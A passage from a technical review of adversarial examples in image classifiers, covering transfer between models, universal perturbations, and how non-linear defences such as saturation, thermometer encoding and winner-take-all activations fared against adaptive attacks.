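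### When transfer succeeds and fails

An attack can work even without a source model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted MNIST 3s and 7s a distance of 4 along the difference between the class means, which is the nearest-centroid direction.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
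| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Some of the best evidence for a common linear direction comes from Tramèr and colleagues. They prove that a shift between the class means in pixel space transfers to a model if the model's features respond roughly linearly, so that they mostly move between their own class means. Of the four models tested, only the convolutional network failed this condition, and it was also the hardest to fool. Linearity along the shared direction may therefore matter, although four models on one easy task cannot establish this.

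They then built a case where transfer fails. On ordinary images of the digits 3 and 7, more than 60% of attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They then altered two central pixels in each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can classify these images perfectly by multiplying the two pixels, which a linear model cannot do. Both models could still be attacked directly, but attacks on one no longer fooled the other.

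The failure shows that two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. It does not favour either explanation of transfer, because the quadratic model no longer resembled a linear classifier and had also learned a different feature.

### Gradient alignment and recent transfer studies

If the linear explanation is right, the cosine similarity between two models' input gradients should predict how well adversarial examples transfer between them. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that it predicted transfer almost perfectly across different arrangements of one defence built from autoencoders. These arrangements had much in common, so the result may not extend to unrelated networks.

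*FlyHack* (2026) reports mixed results for models of the fly's visual system and small convolutional networks. At a fixed budget, half of the attacks transferred between convolutional networks of the same size, even though the average cosine between their gradients was −0.08. The fly models had an average cosine of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 61%. When the perturbations were scaled separately for each source model, the convolutional networks had the higher transfer rate, at 29% compared with 15% for the fly models. This is weak evidence against the linear explanation, because the convolutional rates are based on only 24 outcomes and an average cosine near zero can include pairs whose gradients are well aligned.

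Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that adversarially trained image classifiers are sensitive to similar perturbations. Attacks can transfer better between two such classifiers with different architectures than between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one with the same architecture. The 2014 explanation does not predict this difference if all the networks resemble the same linear classifier, although adversarial training may weaken that resemblance.

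Wang and colleagues also warn that common tests exaggerate transfer. An attack that seeks any wrong label and can change each pixel by up to 16/255 can succeed by damaging the image, without exploiting a weakness the models share. They prefer to limit the change to 4/255 or to require a chosen label. When they did both, most attacks almost never transferred. The MNIST experiments of 2014 and 2017 used much larger changes per pixel, which may have inflated their transfer rates too.

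*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks produce more transferable attacks than ordinary ones, and attributes this to their reliance on parts of objects that many models use. The result can also fit the linear explanation, since adversarially trained networks tend to be more locally linear. The advantage may depend on the kind of adversarial training, because in the 2014 experiments, examples from the FGSM-trained maxout network fooled the ordinary one only 40.9% of the time.

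An attack called LinBP provides better support for the linear explanation. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes how LinBP improves transfer by skipping the non-linear activations when it computes the gradient. Ignoring which units are active in the source model may leave a direction closer to what the networks share.

Transfer depends on architecture and training history more than a single reference classifier would suggest. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found high transfer between two convolutional networks with skip connections, generally low transfer from vision transformers to convolutional networks, and extremely high transfer between transformers that divide images into patches of the same size. For detectors of AI-generated faces and other deepfakes, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*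 (2026) links transfer mainly to a shared backbone network for one attack, and to shared pretraining and training data for another.

### One perturbation for many images

The 2014 paper also claims that adversarial perturbations generalise across images because their direction matters more than the starting point. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested how many images a single perturbation can fool. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't fool the model on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that crosses the decision boundary, then brings the total back within the size limit.

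The resulting perturbations altered pixels by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 and changed the networks' labels for 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. On networks other than the one used to make them, they changed 39% to 74% of labels.

A linear classifier would behave somewhat like this, because adding a fixed perturbation changes its class scores by the same amounts on every image, so images tend to move towards whichever class gains most. The universal perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels. However, a perturbation of comparable length computed for a single image worked much less well on other images, so the networks were far from having the same gradient everywhere.

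Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the effect partly to decision boundaries having similar orientations near different images. They collected the shortest adversarial perturbations for many images and found the 100 directions that best summarised them. A random combination of those directions fooled 38% of new images, while a random vector of the same length drawn from all input directions fooled 10%. The specially constructed perturbation fooled 85%.

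To explain the rest, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned to curvature. They argue that boundaries bend towards many images along the same directions. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and a step of length t runs parallel to it. A flat boundary is never reached. In their curved model, the step crosses once

κ(t² + 1) ≥ 1,

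where κ measures the curvature. With κ = 0.01, a step of about 10 is enough, and the opposite step works too.

They tested this on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. From 100 training images, they found the directions along which the boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the small subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, more than random vectors from a subspace built from the boundary's orientations alone. LeNet shared some of the curved directions with a network of a different architecture, which could explain why universal perturbations transfer.

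Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present this as the opposite of the linear explanation, and their evidence is strong for universal perturbations. But the 2016 figures imply that a universal perturbation on ImageNet is about 40 times as long as the shortest one for a typical image. A boundary that is nearly flat over the shorter distance can still be strongly curved over the longer one. Curvature is also not always necessary, since in random ReLU networks a single direction that does not depend on the input is enough.

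### Shared weights or shared features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile but predictive features that different networks learn from the same kind of data. They trained five architectures on images whose labels matched only the perturbations made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Nakkiran's perturbations, which do not exploit such features, were designed not to transfer.

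This supports shared features, but it does not rule out shared linear weights, because the data determine a linear classifier's weights. If a faint pattern predicts the label, two linear models trained on the data will both give it weight, so both explanations predict transfer.

How well adversarial examples transfer between linear models depends heavily on the training data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks that compress their inputs through a narrow linear layer. Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data led the networks to arrange their features more alike. Linearity alone is therefore not enough for transfer. The 2014 explanation allows for this, since it requires similar weights, but the training data then account for most of the transfer.

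Researchers could better distinguish between shared linear behaviour and shared features as causes of transfer by varying how linear networks are under small perturbations. They would train pairs of networks on the same data and match their accuracy. If shared linear behaviour causes transfer, adversarial examples should transfer less often as the networks become more curved. If shared features cause it, the examples should still transfer between curved networks that use the same features.

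A simpler test would remove the part of each perturbation that changes the scores of a linear classifier trained on the same data. If perturbations transfer because the models resemble that classifier, transfer should largely disappear. The altered 3s and 7s allow another version of the test, because no linear model can detect their useful pattern. If an attack on the two central pixels transferred between two separately trained quadratic models, a shared feature would have produced transfer without a shared linear classifier. That result would refute the proposed source of the models' similarity but not the dot-product argument, since their gradients could still agree at each image.

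## Whether less linear architectures resist attack

The 2014 paper predicts that sufficiently non-linear models will resist attack. Its main example is the radial basis function (RBF) network. Researchers have since built several networks meant to be less linear, mostly as defences. These did well in their first tests, but those tests relied on gradients. Strong non-linearity can make gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing any of the examples.

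### Wrong but unsure

An RBF unit stores a centre μ and responds to an input x according to its distance from that centre:

p(x) = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²),

where β sets how quickly the response fades. At ε = 0.25, FGSM made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, fewer than the softmax classifier or the maxout network did. The RBF network's average confidence was only 1.2% on its mistakes, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when fooled. By the usual definition, which counts wrong labels, the network was far from immune. The paper gives no error rate for unaltered digits, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes FGSM caused.

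A simple case shows how confidence and correctness can come apart. Suppose that each class has one centre and that all classes share the same β. The comparison between two classes is then

log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = 2β(μ₁ − μ₂)·x + constant.

The squared terms cancel, so the boundary between the classes is flat, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the comparison by 2βε‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁, as with any linear classifier. The curvature affects only how strongly the winning unit responds. If β differs between classes, the cancellation is incomplete and the boundaries curve. Still, a model's confidence can be strongly non-linear even when its decision boundaries are nearly flat. This may be why the RBF network so often assigned the same wrong class as the softmax classifier in the transfer experiment.

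The type of output also affects the comparison of confidence. The ten probabilities of a softmax classifier add up to 1, so the largest is always at least 10%. RBF responses need not add up to 1, and all ten can be close to zero. The RBF network made no errors on the noise images from the 2014 paper. Replacing the maxout network's softmax with ten independent sigmoids lowered its error on these images from 98.35% to 68%, so part of the RBF network's advantage probably comes from being able to reject every class.

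Rejecting random noise is also much easier than rejecting noise an attacker has chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on random noise, but a single FGSM step from a noise image could still fool it. They don't report this test for the RBF network.

Low confidence in mistakes is useful if a system can decline to answer. The RBF network's mistakes had an average confidence of 1.2%, so at most 2.4% of them could have had a confidence of 50% or more, and a 50% threshold would have blocked nearly all of them. It would probably have rejected many ordinary digits too, since the network's average confidence on those was 60.6%. An attacker could also aim for a confident mistake, whereas FGSM is designed only to lower confidence in the right answer.

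RBF units also generalise poorly, because a digit shifted by a few pixels can be far from the stored centre. Deep RBF networks might have overcome this, but they were among the quadratic models that Goodfellow and colleagues could not train well. The 2014 paper therefore contains no example of a non-linear model that is both accurate and robust.

### Gradient masking

FGSM fails especially easily under gradient masking. If the score is flat at x but drops a short distance away, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. If the score rises briefly before it falls, FGSM may step in the wrong direction. PGD can follow a smooth curve, but it also fails if the gradient is uninformative at every step. Catastrophic overfitting shows that training can cause the same problem in an ordinary architecture.

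Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several warning signs:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients works better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.
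- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

The last sign is conclusive evidence of a weak attack, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on uninformative gradients, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. PGD training, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

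### Saturating networks

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) tried to move networks away from the linear regime that the 2014 paper blamed. The idea came from the branches of biological neurons, where electrical switching lets only about 10 to 100 inputs add up linearly. A training penalty pushes each unit towards a flat part of its activation function. For a ReLU, which is flat below zero, the penalty is max(0, z), where z is the unit's weighted sum. For a sigmoid, it is the slope.

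The table gives accuracy on MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

| Network | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.02 to 2.9 percentage points. Iterative attacks also often failed. In some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the saturated network kept its original label after 30 million steps, while attacks on the ordinary network usually succeeded within ten steps. Nayebi and Ganguli took this as a sign of robustness. But the attack placed no limit on the size of the change, and Athalye and colleagues later described the failure of such attacks as a warning sign.

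Saturation can remove the gradient without moving the decision boundary. For example, a sigmoid unit with a weighted sum of 0.2 outputs 0.55. Multiplying its weights and bias by 100 raises the sum to 20. The true slope is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. The unit's output still crosses 0.5 at the same inputs, because multiplying the sum by 100 doesn't change its sign. Any perturbation that pushes the original unit across this boundary therefore does the same to the saturated one.

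Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found this numerical problem when they rebuilt the fully connected networks. For 97.9% of images, every entry of the saturated sigmoid network's gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM did not change those images. The network's accuracy was 96.6% under ordinary FGSM but only 1.7% when they calculated the gradient more stably. For the saturated ReLU network, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way.

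Their improved attack still took only one step, in a direction calculated at the original image, and it fooled the saturated networks on more than nine images in ten. The networks were extremely non-linear when judged by their exact gradients, but over the length of an attack they had much the same weakness as a nearly linear network.

Nayebi and Ganguli also proposed a linear explanation for the robustness they had measured. Saturated networks had a few large weights and many close to zero. To see whether this could help by itself, they considered a linear classifier that compares an image with two stored patterns, w₁ and w₂, at right angles to each other. An ℓ∞ attack on an image equal to w₁ succeeds if

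ε > ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁.

Concentrating the weights in a few coordinates makes the denominator smaller relative to the numerator, which is also why the concentrated problem was harder to attack than the thin one. With 20,000 coordinates, drawing the weights from a heavier-tailed distribution raised the threshold by almost 40% compared with normally distributed weights, after adjusting for the average size of a coordinate. Drawing them from the saturated networks' weights instead of the ordinary networks' raised it by up to 300%. So even if the saturated networks had been robust, non-linearity might not have been the reason.

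### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, changed the input instead of the activation function. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The next layer can give each level its own weight, so even a single unit can respond more strongly to mid-grey than to black or white, which a weighted sum of ordinary pixel values cannot do.

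Buckman et al. reported that the encoding raised the best accuracy under the strongest known attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. They also presented evidence that the encoding helped networks find more non-linear decision boundaries. Ordinary gradient attacks cannot work directly on ones and zeros, so they designed an attack for the encoded inputs and used it for both training and testing.

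Athalye and colleagues attacked encoded networks using the gradient of a smooth approximation to the encoding. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.031.

| Network | Original attack | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PGD training without the encoding | not applicable | 47% |

The original tests already suggested that the attack with full access to the network was weak. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only to 80%, whereas adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. The encoded network probably ended up less robust than the one without the encoding because it had trained against a weak attack.

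The encoding's steps also limit an attacker less than they appear to. If the next layer gives all ten levels of a pixel the same weight, its response to that pixel is a staircase that follows a straight line, with zero gradient except at the steps. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push a pixel over the next threshold only if the pixel is within 0.031 of it. With thresholds 0.1 apart and evenly spread pixel values, 31% of pixels are that close. Each of those pixels moves up a whole step of 0.1, so the average change is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without the encoding. Over thousands of pixels, the attacker can therefore shift the total about as far as before.

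Real networks can give the levels unequal weights, which makes the response truly non-linear. But this doesn't necessarily make the network harder to attack, since a large weight on one level lets a tiny change in a pixel near that level's threshold have a large effect.

### Winner-take-all activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, went further and made the network discontinuous. Their activation function keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. They hoped to hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks rather than eliminate them.

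Suppose a layer has outputs of 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, k is 2, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1, 2, −2 and 0.5. The layer keeps only the first two outputs, so the unit receives 5 + 6.02 = 11.02. If a small perturbation raises the third output from 3.00 to 3.02, the layer keeps it instead of the second, and the unit receives 5 − 6.04 = −1.04. ReLUs would keep all four outputs, and the same perturbation would change the sum only from 5.52 to 5.48.

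A winner-take-all network is still piecewise linear, but its output can jump at the boundaries between linear pieces. A ReLU's output is zero when it switches on or off, so crossing a boundary in a ReLU network changes the slope without causing a jump. In a winner-take-all layer, a unit can drop out while its output is large. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input is very likely to change the set of winners, unless it only scales the input up or down. For the proof to cover changes half as large relative to the input, the layer must be roughly four times as wide. They argue that training still works because small changes to the weights cause these jumps much less often.

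Xiao and colleagues tested several architectures with ordinary and adversarial training. They found that winner-take-all networks were more robust than ReLU networks under every attack they tried, including PGD. Under a PGD attack, the class scores of a winner-take-all ResNet-18 jumped erratically as the perturbation grew, whereas those of a ReLU network changed smoothly.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including the winner-take-all network, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. *Beware the Black-Box* describes the attack on the winner-take-all network as a longer run of PGD with an averaged gradient estimate. Averaging can recover a trend that isn't visible from the slope at a single point, as in the one-dimensional function whose slopes alternate between 30 and −10.

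Tramèr and colleagues also use the winner-take-all defence to illustrate a problem with combining a defence with adversarial training. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist stronger attacks. Many of the combinations they examined were less robust than adversarial training alone.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also questions the claim that winner-take-all networks resist attacks that do not use their gradients. Xiao and colleagues had tested only a weak transfer attack not adapted to the defence, and had not considered an attacker who could query the network and use its training data.

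The mechanism itself gives little reason to expect robustness. Dense jumps give an attacker more ways to change the label, even if those ways are harder to find.

### A filter modelled on the retina

Researchers were still using the linearity hypothesis to justify non-linear defences in 2026. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, placed a filter modelled on the retina in front of three standard image networks. Each pixel drives a simulated light-sensitive cell, and electrical connections called gap junctions let current flow between neighbouring cells. The voltage V of a cell follows

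c·dV/dt = −g_L(V − E) + g Σ(Vⱼ − V) + I,

where the sum runs over its neighbours and I is the current produced by the pixel. The constants c, g_L, g and E describe the cell and its connections. After simulating 300 milliseconds, the filter takes each cell's largest absolute voltage and rescales these values to form a new image.

The networks classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images. In some runs, Yue and colleagues trained them with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The FGSM attacks had a budget of 0.015, and the PGD attacks took 30 steps with a budget of 0.03.

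| Network behind the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, trained with noise | PGD, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94% | 47.52% | 75.71% | 83.09% |
| VGG19 | 70.89% | 68.41% | 69.92% | 69.13% |
| Inception V3 | 56.04% | 43.61% | 79.44% | 84.98% |

Networks protected by JPEG compression or by reducing the number of brightness levels were only about 20% accurate under FGSM and 10% under PGD. But after training with noise, two of the three filtered networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, even though PGD took more steps and had twice the budget.

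The likely reason is that Yue and colleagues calculated each perturbation from the image network alone, without accounting for the filter, and then passed the altered image through the filter. PGD's perturbations may have fit the unfiltered network more closely, so less of their effect survived filtering.

Yue and colleagues also rewrote the filter as a 600-layer recurrent network through which gradients can pass. FGSM and PGD then succeeded, with perturbations similar to those that fool an unprotected network. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient, but suggest that human vision may still benefit because the brain sends no feedback to the retina. However, an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient of the whole system even if no signal flows backwards within it.

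They also found that DeepFool needed more than ten times as many steps to find its smallest perturbation for the filtered network as for the others. Athalye and colleagues had warned against treating such a difference as robustness, because a slower attack can still succeed at the same perturbation budget.

### Measuring the filter's non-linearity

Yue and colleagues also measured local linearity directly. They increased the FGSM step and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell, which gives a curve m(ε). If ε* is the smallest step that causes a misclassification, they drew a straight line n(ε) from zero to the point on the curve at 2ε* and calculated

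N = √Σ(m(ε) − n(ε))²,

adding up the squared gaps at intervals of 0.001. A larger N means a less linear response. They report that the filtered network was more non-linear than the other defences and take this as a sign of greater robustness.

The measure is biased towards that conclusion, because N depends on ε* as well as on the shape of the curve. If two networks have curves of the same shape and height but one has an ε* four times as large, its sum has four times as many terms and its N is twice as large. A network that withstands larger steps will therefore tend to look less linear. Large steps also push pixels to black or white, where they can't move further, and this bends the curve even for a linear classifier. The FGSM direction came from the network without the filter, so the curve is weak evidence of how the filtered network responds along its own gradient.

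The filter may not be very non-linear. Its voltage equation is linear apart from a constant, and so is the current's dependence on the pixel. The only non-linear steps are selecting the peak voltage and rescaling the image. Much of the filter's effect is probably ordinary smoothing, which would weaken fine-grained perturbations that an attacker had calculated without taking the filter into account.

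### Non-linearity at the scale of an attack

None of these designs combined high accuracy with robustness once researchers used suitable attacks. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept some robustness, but training explains that better than non-linearity, because PGD training gave better results without the encoding. Transformers also depart from linearity, because their attention layers multiply activations together instead of only weighting and adding them. They were not designed as a defence, and the ordinary Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested lost all its accuracy at a budget of 1/255.

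These failures do not rule out a robust non-linear design. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the techniques they defeated might help, if a strong evaluation confirms it. The robust network that Goodfellow and colleagues described, nearly constant around each image, would be highly non-linear overall. Saturation was an attempt to produce these flat regions. The networks that Brendel and Bethge attacked were flat at most images, but the flat regions were too narrow to contain all the perturbations that the attack budget allowed.

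A defender of the 2014 prediction could argue that these designs never tested it, because they were non-linear only at very small scales. Thermometer encoding with equal weights leaves the attacker's total shift unchanged, and a single step fooled the saturated networks. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the prediction much less useful to designers, because changing the activation function or the encoding does not ensure that a network is less linear over the length of an attack. Wide enough random networks are nearly linear along the gradient with almost any continuous activation.
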